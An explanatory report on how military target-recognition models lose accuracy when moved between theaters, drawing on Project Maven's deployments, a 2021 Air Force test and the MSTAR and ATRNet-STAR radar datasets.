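# Moving target-recognition models between theaters, and how a system can tell it has left familiar conditions

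## What changes when a recognition model is moved

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects and identifies objects of military interest in sensor data, such as vehicles in drone video, ships in radar images or mines in sonar. Current systems mostly learn from labeled examples, so their performance depends on where the examples came from. Suppose engineers train a vehicle detector on drone video of a desert, and an air force then flies it over a country under snow. In the desert footage, vehicles were dark against pale ground and trailed dust. In the snow, their roofs are white, their shadows are faint, and a drift may hide half the outline of a parked truck. The software still draws boxes, each with a label and a score, so an operator who looks only at the boxes may not notice that anything is wrong. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that when the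 US military's Project Maven moved to Ukraine, algorithms that had worked over desert could not recognize objects in snow.

*Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), a paper on a Lockheed Martin system, traces automated target recognition (ATR) to the radar detection of enemy bombers in the Second World War. It treats ATR as a synonym for object detection and classification in computer science. Detection determines whether an object of interest is present and where it is. Classification assigns the object to a category, such as tank or truck, and identification narrows that to a model or even an individual. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic design, which Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts proposed in 1993 for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a radar that builds a detailed image by combining echoes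 collected along a flight path. A fast first pass removes empty background, a second pass separates real targets from natural clutter, and a classifier labels what remains. Moving the system to a new theater can damage any of these stages. If the classifier mislabels a truck as a tank, someone may catch the error on the screen, but a truck discarded in the first pass never appears there.

### Why a good test score does not travel

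Developers usually train a model on part of their labeled images and report its score on the rest. This method relies on what Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call the closed-world assumption, that training images, test images and images in use all come from one distribution. The assumption is almost guaranteed to hold between training and test images, because the same cameras took them at the same sites on the same days, often of the same individual vehicles. The score gives little information about how the model will perform on images from anywhere else.

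Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) report in *YOLOatr* that a detector's accuracy fell sharply at a longer distance within the same desert. They trained it to find four vehicle types in thermal images, using a US Army collection of one-minute clips filmed at 30 frames a second while each vehicle drove in a circle, at distances from 1 to 5 kilometers. On held-out frames from the training distances, 1.0 to 2.5 kilometers, the detector reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.996. mAP runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. At 3.0 kilometers, the detector reached only 0.377. The extra half kilometer made the vehicles smaller and changed the clutter around them. The 0.996 is also inflated, because neighboring frames of a clip are near copies, and a test frame can show the same vehicle a fraction of a second after a training frame.

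In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organization TNO measured how an infrared vehicle detector's performance changed between datasets. The detector scored 63.3 out of 100 on a stricter version of mAP when tested on held-out images from the three drone datasets that supplied its training data. It scored 50.8 on a fourth dataset with a similar viewpoint and 25.6 on a fifth, filmed from much lower. Adding real infrared images from each new dataset to the training data raised those scores to 67.5 and 52.3.

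That retraining helps explain the losses, because a low score in a new place can reflect both the model's unfamiliarity with the place and the difficulty of the images. On the fourth dataset, training on local data raised the detector's score above its home score, so unfamiliarity can account for the whole loss. On the fifth, it recovered 26.7 of the 37.7 points lost. The remaining 11 points may be missing because the images are harder, or only because about a thousand local training images were too few.

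A desert-trained detector moved to snow would probably face two problems at once: the conditions would be unfamiliar, and snow makes vehicles hard to detect anyway. *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)* (Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues, 2023) points out that snow hides the features detectors rely on, and that even people struggle to pick out snow-covered cars from the air. The researchers trained detectors on drone footage from northern Sweden, most of it snowy, and tested them on similar footage. The best reached 0.56 on the lenient mAP that Safdar and colleagues use.

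*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives a further reason to distrust a development score, in the context of hospital software. Developers reuse the same test set through many rounds of design, and information about it leaks into their choices. After deployment, images arrive without correct answers, so nobody can readily measure how well the model performs on them.

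### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Write *x* for an image and *y* for its correct label. The joint distribution of the two factors in either order:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(x) describes which images appear, and p(y) describes how common each class is. The term p(y | x) gives the probability of each label for a given image, and p(x | y) describes what members of a class look like. The usual kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

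Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while the right answer for a given input stays the same. A military example is a move from desert to snow, where a tank looks different but is still a tank. The same kind of shift occurs when a satellite model trained on summer images is run in winter. Castro and colleagues give a medical example, in which a model is trained on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine and then used on scans from conventional 1.5-tesla machines. A model can fail under covariate shift even though no right answer has changed, because a trained network only approximates p(y | x) and fits that approximation where training images are plentiful. Elsewhere it extrapolates, and no training examples have corrected the result.

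In label shift, p(y) changes. Some classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. For example, tanks make up a smaller share of vehicles when a unit moves from the front line to a city full of civilian traffic. A satellite ship detector has far fewer ships to find on open ocean than in a busy strait. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives the medical example of disease rates that differ between hospitals or regions. Hodge and colleagues extend the term to cover a class that was missing from training, such as a vehicle that an army introduced after data collection ended.

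Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), meaning that the correct label for a given input changes. After an opponent sets out convincing decoys, an image that once indicated a missile launcher may instead show a plywood copy. If a mapping agency raises the minimum tree cover for "forest", the same satellite pixels may need a different label. In medicine, revised diagnostic criteria or clinical guidelines can cause concept shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* ranks it as the most severe form of shift, and it is also the hardest to notice, because the images can look exactly as they did before.

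Real moves rarely keep to one kind. Desert to snow changes the background, but it probably also brings different vehicles in different proportions.

### The same detector with fewer targets

Label shift can ruin a model's usefulness without any change in how the model treats a given object. Take a detector with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it raises an alarm for 90% of targets, and 95% specificity, meaning that it stays silent for 95% of everything else. Run it on 10,000 objects in two places:

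| | 10% are targets | 1% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms (90% of targets) | 900 | 90 |
| Other objects | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms (5% of other objects) | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 15% |

In both places, an alarm multiplies the odds that an object is a target by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Where the odds start at 1 to 9, an alarm raises them to 2 to 1. They reach only 2 to 11 in the place where they start at 1 to 99, so most alarms there are false.

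The share of targets does vary this much between real datasets. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, cut overhead images into small square tiles. Small vehicles appeared in 6.3% of the tiles they sampled for training from the public DOTA collection (28,453 of 455,099) and in 0.7% of the Utah tiles (15,631 of 2,142,849). If the detector above judged whole tiles with these shares of targets, 55% of its alarms would be correct on the DOTA tiles and 12% on the Utah tiles.

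Anyone who knows the new share of targets can redo this arithmetic and correct the model's probabilities. The correction takes little work, but *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that it assumes no other shift is present, and that a change in how images look can affect a model's outputs much as a change in disease prevalence does. Likewise, if a tank detector raises half as many alarms after a move, there may be half as many tanks, or the detector may be missing half of them.

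### Target, scene, sensor and opponent

In ATR, operating conditions are the states of target, scene and sensor under which a recognition model is trained or used. Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon (2007), in *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment*, sort them into sensor, environment and target, and add the training of the algorithm as a fourth category. Training belongs on the list because it determines which conditions are familiar to a model. Snow, for example, is an ordinary condition for a model trained in Lapland but a shift for one trained in Iraq. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, note that recognition from stored examples is limited to the scenarios in the reference database. Radar researchers accordingly separate "standard" conditions, which are close to the training data, from "extended" ones.

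Target changes include a turned turret, a different configuration or other materials on the hull. They matter a great deal in radar. Zhou and colleagues explain that even a small change of viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. Scene changes cover terrain, season, vegetation and clutter. Sensor changes cover the camera or radar itself, its resolution, and its height and viewing angle.

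The effects of scene and sensor are hard to separate in practice, but one of the TNO experiments partly does so. Eker and colleagues took ordinary color photographs of the new places, converted them to grayscale, and added them to the infrared training data. Although these photographs contain no heat information, they raised the scores by 8.5 points in the nearer case and 8.1 in the farther one, compared with 16.7 and 26.7 for real infrared images. Exposure to the new scenes, object sizes and viewpoints therefore made up about half of what the detector had lacked in the nearer case and under a third in the farther one.

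Opponents belong in a separate category because, unlike weather, an enemy that wants to go unrecognized looks for images that a model gets wrong. Yu (2022), in *Automatic Target Recognition from an Engineering Perspective*, lists the increasingly adversarial nature of recognition among the field's basic difficulties. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, July 2026) reported that Russian trucks now had zebra stripes, a pattern unlikely to appear in training data. Opponents can also jam a radar. A test set collected before the conflict contains none of these countermeasures, however varied its terrain.

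### Spurious cues

Some failures after a move come from spurious cues the model learned in training. A spurious cue is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the background behind a target. If nearly every vehicle in the desert footage trails dust, dust helps to predict "vehicle", and training rewards a network for using it. Testing on held-out images from the same collection cannot reveal this reliance on dust, because dust helps to predict the right answer in those images too.

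In Fang and colleagues' images of Selwyn, New Zealand, vehicles mostly sit within orderly road networks, while their Utah images include many off-road vehicles on sand and rock. Four detectors trained on the New Zealand images all scored at least 25.7 points lower in Utah, on a 100-point precision scale, than detectors of the same designs trained on Utah images. The detectors may have learned to use roads as a cue for cars, but this is a guess, because the experiment did not isolate the cause and the vehicles, terrain and lighting also differed.

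### What a confidence score measures

The natural hope is that a model's confidence will drop when it leaves familiar conditions. Many classifiers compute a raw score z for each class and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax probabilities compare the classes on a model's list and do not measure whether an image resembles the training data. Suppose an image gets raw scores of 9 for tank, 5 for truck and 4 for car. Softmax gives tank 98%. Another image scores 1, −3 and −4, which is much weaker evidence for every class, but softmax again gives tank 98% because it uses only the differences between scores. The probabilities must also add up to one, so the 98% assumes that the object is a tank, a truck or a car. A "background" class helps less than one might expect, since the network learned what background looks like from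 the desert. Measuring familiarity takes a separate calculation, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which scores how much an input differs from the training data.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the boxes it scores at 80% are correct. Calibration depends on the data as well as the model, so a move can break it. In the prevalence example, a system that attached 67% confidence to every alarm would be perfectly calibrated at the first location and badly overconfident at the second. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) analyzes the common shortcut of averaging a radar detector's confidence to estimate its accuracy without labels, and finds that the average tends to be too high under distribution shift. Raising the alarm threshold does not solve the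 problem either. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) notes that confidence scores determine which predictions pass a threshold, but not what balance of hits and false alarms that threshold achieves under current conditions.

A system that could recognize unfamiliar conditions could abstain, meaning that it declines to answer and a person or a safe default takes over. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, so a detector that refuses 300 of 1,000 images has a coverage of 70%. Its error rate means little without that figure, because a system can avoid every error by never answering.

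Moving a recognition model therefore raises the questions of how much accuracy it loses and whether the system can detect the loss. Each theater, or region of operations, has its own terrain, climate, equipment and opponent, so measuring the loss requires labeled images from the new one. A force that has just arrived seldom has them. The system must detect the loss without labels, using the incoming images and the model's own outputs, early enough for someone to act on the warning.

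## Project Maven in Afghanistan, the Philippines and Ukraine

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, which its analysts could not watch fast enough. It is now the best-documented case of a military moving fielded recognition software between theaters. Maven's computer vision models, which mark objects in images, failed when they were moved. The name "Maven" also covers the Maven Smart System, a digital map developed by the company Palantir that combines the models' detections with other intelligence and helps officers choose and strike targets.

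Most public information about the models' accuracy comes from Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's 2026 review of the book, notes that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Manson relied instead on hundreds of interviews.

### Where the training data came from

Maven's early models were adapted from commercial ones. Manson told Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that the models could initially recognize the tiers of a wedding cake, bridal veils and a groom's suit. They needed labeled military footage to recognize anything on a battlefield.

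That footage came from the wars the United States was already fighting. Manson told The Wire China that American drones were flying over places like Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan, and that working software might save lives there. The team also had access to several years of older video, but it was stored in cupboards and did not work with current systems. Somalia came first for reasons that had little to do with data. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that a failure there would not upset many people, and that someone on the project knew a commander in the country. The training set therefore reflected where the US was fighting and who would cooperate, and nobody had designed it to cover the places where the models might later have to work.

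Labeling was another bottleneck. The team first used volunteers from the military services, whose work was inconsistent and who sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. It then turned to companies, with mixed results. According to The Economist's review of the book, *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), a single algorithm needs up to 10,000 accurately labeled images. Adding another country or season to the training data therefore takes a lot of work.

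The models performed badly at first even in the places that supplied their data. In Somalia they labeled clouds as school buses. They also processed each video frame separately, so the box marking an object could vanish and reappear while the object stayed in view. The operators found this distracting and stopped using the software. After a specialist persuaded them to try again, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Kraus reports, however, that more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong. In Afghanistan in 2018, the software labeled trees as people and rocks as buildings.

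Maven improved with use. Once, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned drone strike, and the strike was called off. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second.

### Losses in the Philippines and Ukraine

According to The Economist's review, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. Manson gave The Wire China a figure of 30% or lower and said the objects were different too. No published account separates the effect of the new background from that of the new objects.

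The drop from 70% to 30%, a relative loss of 57%, is believable because controlled experiments do produce failures on this scale. The infrared vehicle detector that TNO tested lost 60% of its score on the dataset filmed from a much lower height. The two scores measure different things, so the comparison is only rough.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US forces in Europe began using Maven to find Russian equipment there, and the scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The models failed in snow and had trouble with tanks, which were probably rare in the training footage because the insurgents in Maven's earlier theaters had few. The models also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were useless for battle damage assessment, or establishing what a strike has destroyed. An officer relying on them might have ordered a second strike on a wreck.

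The Army had tried the software on tanks before. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg story about a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in which a program picked a decommissioned tank out of satellite images and soldiers confirmed the choice. Success with a single tank in summer could not show how well the program would identify an armored column in winter.

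Some of the trouble in Ukraine came from data transmission rather than recognition. Manson said in Fresh Air's *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (2026) that the system often took eight seconds to load because data was crossing the Atlantic as many as four times. Packets sometimes dropped out on the way. Someone watching the map could not have told whether the model had missed a tank or the tank's data had never arrived.

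In Manson's account, it was people who noticed that detections were missing. They had good reason to expect tanks, since a long line of them was heading for Kyiv. In a quieter theater, people could have taken the lack of detections to mean that nothing was there.

### Retraining during the invasion

To improve the algorithms, the US collected more satellite images, including many of the column of tanks on the road to Kyiv, and sent them to the companies that supplied the algorithms. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the military called Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for better algorithms and had them retrained overnight. The images of the column were useful for training because they showed many examples of the right target, in the right weather, at a known location.

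Detection scores began to rise again, but Manson has not said in her interviews how far they rose or when. "Overnight" describes a round of retraining, and she told The Wire China that the full recovery took time. Kraus gives the best indication of how long it took. By May 2022, after some early technical difficulties, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing the Ukrainians "points of interest", the official euphemism for potential targets. That suggests the system became useful within about three months.

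Even this is weak evidence that retraining had fixed the models. The snow, one of the conditions in which they had failed, had melted by May, and engineers had also been repairing the network. It is also hard to tell from the number of points passed, which reached 267 on the busiest day, how many the models missed or how many false ones people had to discard. Improvement evidently continued well after the first spring. David reports in *Command & Deploy*, another review of the book, that upgrades a year later helped the Ukrainians identify mobile missile launchers and air defense radars.

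In 2021–22, the team also cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, according to The Economist's review. The review does not explain how the team chose them. Choosing among existing models can be quicker than training new ones, since it takes only enough local images to rank them. But when a team tests 1,500 models on the same small set of images, some of the top scores are partly luck, and the top-scoring models will usually do worse on the next batch.

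Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, argued that sending AI to the battlefield before it was ready was the only way to improve it and to teach troops how far to trust it (Manson, 2026, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*). The experience in Ukraine partly supports his argument, because images of Russian armor in Ukrainian snow hardly existed before the invasion. But the US was supporting an ally and was not itself under attack, so it could tolerate some weeks of poor detections. Manson thinks algorithms suited to the local terrain and the enemy's weapons are critical in the opening days of a war, when a military most wants the speed that AI promises.

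### Collecting images before a war

The Pentagon has tried to gather data in advance for a possible war over Taiwan. In 2023 it began a large effort to photograph Chinese vessels and train algorithms to detect them. The Economist's review reports that the hard drives on P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft were being wiped after every mission, and that the Navy resisted somewhat before Maven obtained the recordings.

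The algorithms improved enough for officials to show Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that they could recognize a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that their accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data. Some of the algorithms run on small drone boats with a single camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt their tracking of a ship. Even a very large collection of ship photographs can contain few taken through a wet lens.

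Officials argued to Manson that errors matter less at sea, where a missed shot hits water rather than a city. Their argument supports tolerating mistakes in that particular theater, and only if civilian ships have left the area.

### What the percentages measure

Bloomberg published more Pentagon figures in 2024. According to Air Force Times' summary, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times was still relying on these figures in March 2026. The later information from Manson's book and interviews is about particular places and problems, so it does not replace the overall 60% figure.

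None of these reports states exactly what was counted. Suppose a model draws 200 boxes in an area with 100 tanks, and 60 of the boxes each mark a different tank. The model has found 60% of the tanks, but only 30% of its boxes are right. A reporter could fairly call either number the model's accuracy.

If 70% and 30% are the shares of detections that were correct, label shift alone could explain the drop in the Philippines. The odds that a detection was correct fell from 7:3 to 3:7, which would happen if the odds of an object being a target fell to a little under a fifth of their former level. Manson's statement that the models "couldn't recognize anything" there suggests that recognition itself failed, but the percentages aren't enough to determine how much of the drop this failure explains.

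Maven's developers had no human baseline at first, so they could not tell whether an algorithm was better or worse than the analysts it was meant to help. The analysts' 84% score provides one, but it is unclear from the published summaries whether analysts and software saw the same images or how long the analysts had. The summaries also include no human score for bad weather. Analysts presumably do worse in snow too, so comparing Maven's 30% with their 84% would make Maven look worse relative to analysts than it is.

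Maven's defenders reject the comparison. They told Manson that algorithms can search vast territories that no human could cover, then flag possible targets for a person to verify. This is a good point where nobody would otherwise look at the images, because software that finds 60% of the tanks in an unwatched region finds tanks that analysts would have missed.

How well the arrangement works depends on the number of false detections. According to The Economist's review, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometer long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, people would have to reject 4,000 false detections in an area 20 kilometers on a side. Checking also doesn't catch targets the software missed, because a reviewer who sees only the detections has no reason to look elsewhere.

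The podcasts, radio interviews and reviews agree because they all draw on Manson, who also wrote a Bloomberg magazine story about Maven. Kraus praises her neutrality but suggests that her sources may sometimes have given her a curated view. The reported failures are probably the more reliable part of her account, since many of those sources had built or used Maven and had little to gain by inventing failures. The reported recovery in Ukraine reflects well on the same people, and no one has quantified it.

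### The 2021 Air Force test

Manson's interviews don't cover how confident Maven's models were when they failed, but a smaller Air Force case does include this information. In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

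The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for multiple missiles from almost directly overhead. This change, which Defense One calls a subtle tweak, altered the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of targets at once. A missile's outline is different from above than at a slant, and a model trained on one view may have had no examples of the other.

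Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" though it reported 90% confidence. By that estimate, it was wrong about 75 times in 100, compared with about 10 for a calibrated program reporting the same confidence. If most of the scores were near 90%, hiding every detection that scored below 80% would have removed almost none of the errors.

Simpson said this was not the algorithm's fault, because "we fed it the wrong training data." That explains the low accuracy, and overhead images of missiles would probably have helped. But Defense One points out that while developers of self-driving cars can photograph pedestrians from every angle, pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce. Training data will always have gaps, and the test suggests that a model's confidence may not show when it has reached one.

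This is still an officer's spoken summary, with rounded numbers and no sample size. Air Force Times also overstated it in 2026, writing that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", although Simpson was describing a test.

### Maven in 2026

None of this has slowed Maven's adoption. Every US combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System, and NATO began using a version in the spring of 2025. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven a program of record, which gives it dedicated funding, and pushed for its adoption across the military by September. That month Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reported the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

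This growth is poor evidence that the vision models now work well when moved between theaters. The platform takes in more than 150 data feeds and uses large language models to speed up planning, so a command can find it valuable even where image recognition is weak. US forces relied on it heavily in the 2026 war with Iran, striking about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Reporting on the strike that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of that war points to outdated target data rather than failed image recognition. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting, states that Pentagon investigators also blamed overreliance on AI. It also reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, a task for which Palantir denied responsibility.

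## Radar recognition of vehicles: MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

The 2021 Air Force test changed the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles at once, so its result doesn't show which change hurt performance. Radar research can separate such effects more clearly because two public collections of vehicle images, MSTAR from the 1990s and ATRNet-STAR from 2025, record how each image was made. Researchers can therefore change one condition and hold the others roughly fixed. High scores on MSTAR can be misleading, however, because a model can reach 99% while relying heavily on the ground around the vehicle.

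### How radar images a vehicle

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) on an aircraft or drone sends microwave pulses to one side and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it, and the way its phase changes as the radar flies past gives the position along the flight path. Processing turns these measurements into a grayscale image in which stronger echoes appear brighter. Because the radar supplies its own illumination and microwaves pass through cloud, it works at night and in bad weather.

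A truck in such an image looks more like a cluster of bright points than a truck. The brightest points come from corners and from surfaces that face the radar, because both reflect pulses back toward it. The truck also blocks pulses, which leaves a dark shadow behind it. The surroundings appear as clutter, which means echoes from grass, soil, trees and anything else that is not the target. Grainy interference called speckle covers the whole image, and Zhou and colleagues note that it is inherent in this kind of imaging.

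The radar's view of a vehicle depends on two angles, azimuth (the side from which the radar sees the vehicle) and depression (how steeply the radar looks down). Small changes in either angle matter because a flat panel reflects strongly only when it faces the radar. Depression also sets the length of the shadow, which on flat ground equals the object's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle. A truck 3 meters tall casts a shadow of 11 meters at 15° and 1.7 meters at 60°.

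Trees and buildings also interfere. SAR positions echoes by their distance from the radar, and the top of a tall tree can be closer to an airborne radar than its roots. In the image, the treetop then appears on the radar's side of the trunk, overlapping any vehicle parked there. This effect is called layover. A building between the radar and a vehicle can put the vehicle in shadow. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows both effects with images of a single SUV model. Shadows at a factory weakened the SUV's echoes, and nearby trees in woodland added their own.

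The radar's frequency band also matters, because wavelength affects which surfaces and details reflect strongly. The wavelength is about 3.1 centimeters in X band at 9.6 gigahertz and about 2.1 centimeters in Ku band at 14.6 gigahertz. Polarization, the orientation of the wave's electric field, matters as well. A radar can send and receive horizontal (H) or vertical (V) waves, which gives four combinations: HH, HV, VH and VV.

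### The MSTAR benchmark

The MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset contains 14,557 images of ten vehicle types, nearly all of them military and Soviet-designed. An airborne X-band radar from Sandia National Laboratories recorded the images, and the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released them to the public. According to Liu and colleagues, more than half of the studies on SAR target recognition still rely on MSTAR.

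The usual MSTAR test under standard operating conditions trains a network on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and tests it on 3,203 taken at 15°. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes four tests under extended operating conditions, which differ more from the training data. Two use steeper depression angles, up to 45°, one uses different versions of the BMP-2 and T-72 armored vehicles, and one adds artificial noise.

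Deep networks have scored about 99% on MSTAR under standard conditions for several years. But the dataset's vehicles stood on three grassland sites, and most of the public images come from one of them. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, credits Schumacher and Rosenbach with an early warning in 2004. They compared MSTAR with a British dataset and showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images. Each vehicle probably stayed on its own patch of grass, which would let a model identify it from the background, but the collection details that might settle this are not public.

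Shaya repeated the test with a modern network, ConvNeXt, and blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128 by 128 training and test image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Blacking out a smaller square, 64 pixels wide, raised this only to 74.9%, so the clues were spread across the ground and did not depend on anything right beside the vehicle. When the network was given only the central square with the vehicle in it, it scored 98.5%. Either part is enough for a respectable score, so we can't tell from the 99% which part a network is using.

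In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues addressed that question by hiding parts of the test images from a network trained on whole ones. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 27% when the vehicle was hidden and to 33% when the clutter was hidden. The network recognized the BTR-70, an armored personnel carrier, 70% of the time from clutter alone and 6% of the time from the vehicle alone. It also recognized 97% of the ZIL-131 trucks from clutter alone, but the researchers suspect that "ZIL" may have been its default label for images it could not classify.

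Some of these losses come from the masks themselves, because a vehicle on a black background is unlike anything the network had trained on. That helps explain why Belloni's network scored only 34% from the vehicle alone, while Shaya's, which trained on masked images, scored 98.5%. The vehicle contains nearly all the information needed to identify it, but training on whole images does little to make a network learn that information properly.

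Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, put a number on the clutter's share of the decision. They split each image into vehicle (T), shadow (S) and clutter (C), and recorded the network's raw score for the correct class, v, with different regions visible. They then calculated each region's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a region's contribution over every order of adding the regions. For clutter:

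φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Here ∅ is an image with all three regions replaced by noise. Across eight networks, clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of them it exceeded the vehicle's. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also relied most on clutter, which had a 50% share compared with 27% for the vehicle.

Brightness is part of the explanation. The ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness differed between classes but was nearly the same in training and test images, so it helped to identify the class. When Li and colleagues randomly rescaled the clutter to remove this pattern, clutter contributed less to the classification, but the larger networks still used the ground's texture.

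A well-known story describes the same kind of failure, though *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation of its origins, concludes that the events probably never happened. In the version that *Detecting Tanks* quotes, researchers train a neural network to spot tanks hidden in woods, but it fails on new pictures. The training pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell sun from cloud. MSTAR provides evidence of the same problem from public data and repeated measurements.

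### ATRNet-STAR

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology spent nearly two years building ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. A contractor flew a drone carrying radar around 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses and trucks, in city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare-soil scenes. The drone recorded them at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, in all four polarizations and, outside the city, in both bands. Only 11 of the types appear in woodland and on bare soil. Most flights took place at night in light wind, and none in rain or snow.

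The published total is 194,324 images. Shaya points out that this counts each view twice, once projected onto the ground and once along the radar's line of sight, so there are about 97,000 distinct views.

Liu and colleagues tested ten classification methods on the collection. They include ConvNeXt and ViT, two general-purpose image networks, and HDANet, a radar network that also learns to outline the vehicle. Another is SARATR-X, a foundation model, or a network trained on a broad set of images before it is adapted to a particular task. It first learned to fill in hidden patches in about 180,000 radar images.

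| Condition changed | Trained on | Tested on | Training images | SARATR-X | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (40 types) | all conditions | all conditions | 68,091 | 96.4% | 96.4% (SARATR-X) |
| Scene | sandstone, bare soil | city, factory, woodland | 19,584 | 19.5% | 33.6% (HDANet) |
| Azimuth | 0–60° | 60–360° | 18,636 | 26.4% | 29.0% (ViT) |
| Depression | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 24,361 | 39.9% | 43.1% (ConvNeXt) |
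| Polarization | HH | HV, VH, VV | 24,361 | 84.6% | 84.6% (SARATR-X) |
| Band | X | Ku | 27,711 | 89.2% | 89.2% (SARATR-X) |

Changing the scene reduced accuracy the most. SARATR-X scored 20.4% in the city, 18.4% at the factory and 2.7% in woodland, where random guessing among 40 types would score 2.5%. HDANet did best in new scenes, with 27.6% in woodland, but overall it misidentified two vehicles in three. It had scored 89.1% in the matched test, seven points below SARATR-X, so a buyer who chose a model by its matched score would have rejected the one that did best in new scenes.

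Two methods that use the phase of the echoes as well as their strength also did relatively well in new scenes, at 29.7% and 26.1%. But they had the lowest scores of the ten methods when the radar band changed from X to Ku. None of the methods handled every change well.

Viewing angle mattered nearly as much as scene. SARATR-X trained at 15° scored 58.1% at 30°, 41.2% at 45° and 20.5% at 60°. For the azimuth test, it trained on views of each vehicle from only a 60° arc. It did best, at 46.7%, on the arc from 300° to 360°, presumably because vehicles are roughly symmetrical and this arc mirrors the training arc. It scored 12.3% between 240° and 300°.

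Accuracy fell only slightly when the radar band or polarization changed. SARATR-X scored 89% both when trained on X band and tested on Ku band and when trained on Ku and tested on X. Some of the loss in these band tests may come from their smaller training sets, which had less than half as many images as the matched test.

These shifts may not be as harmless as they appear, though. The drone recorded all four polarizations of each view, so the polarization test shows the same vehicles on the same ground from the same angles as the training images. A network that had learned to rely on the ground could still do so. The same probably largely applies to the band test, which uses the same four scenes for both bands. A force that changes radars will usually be looking at different ground as well.

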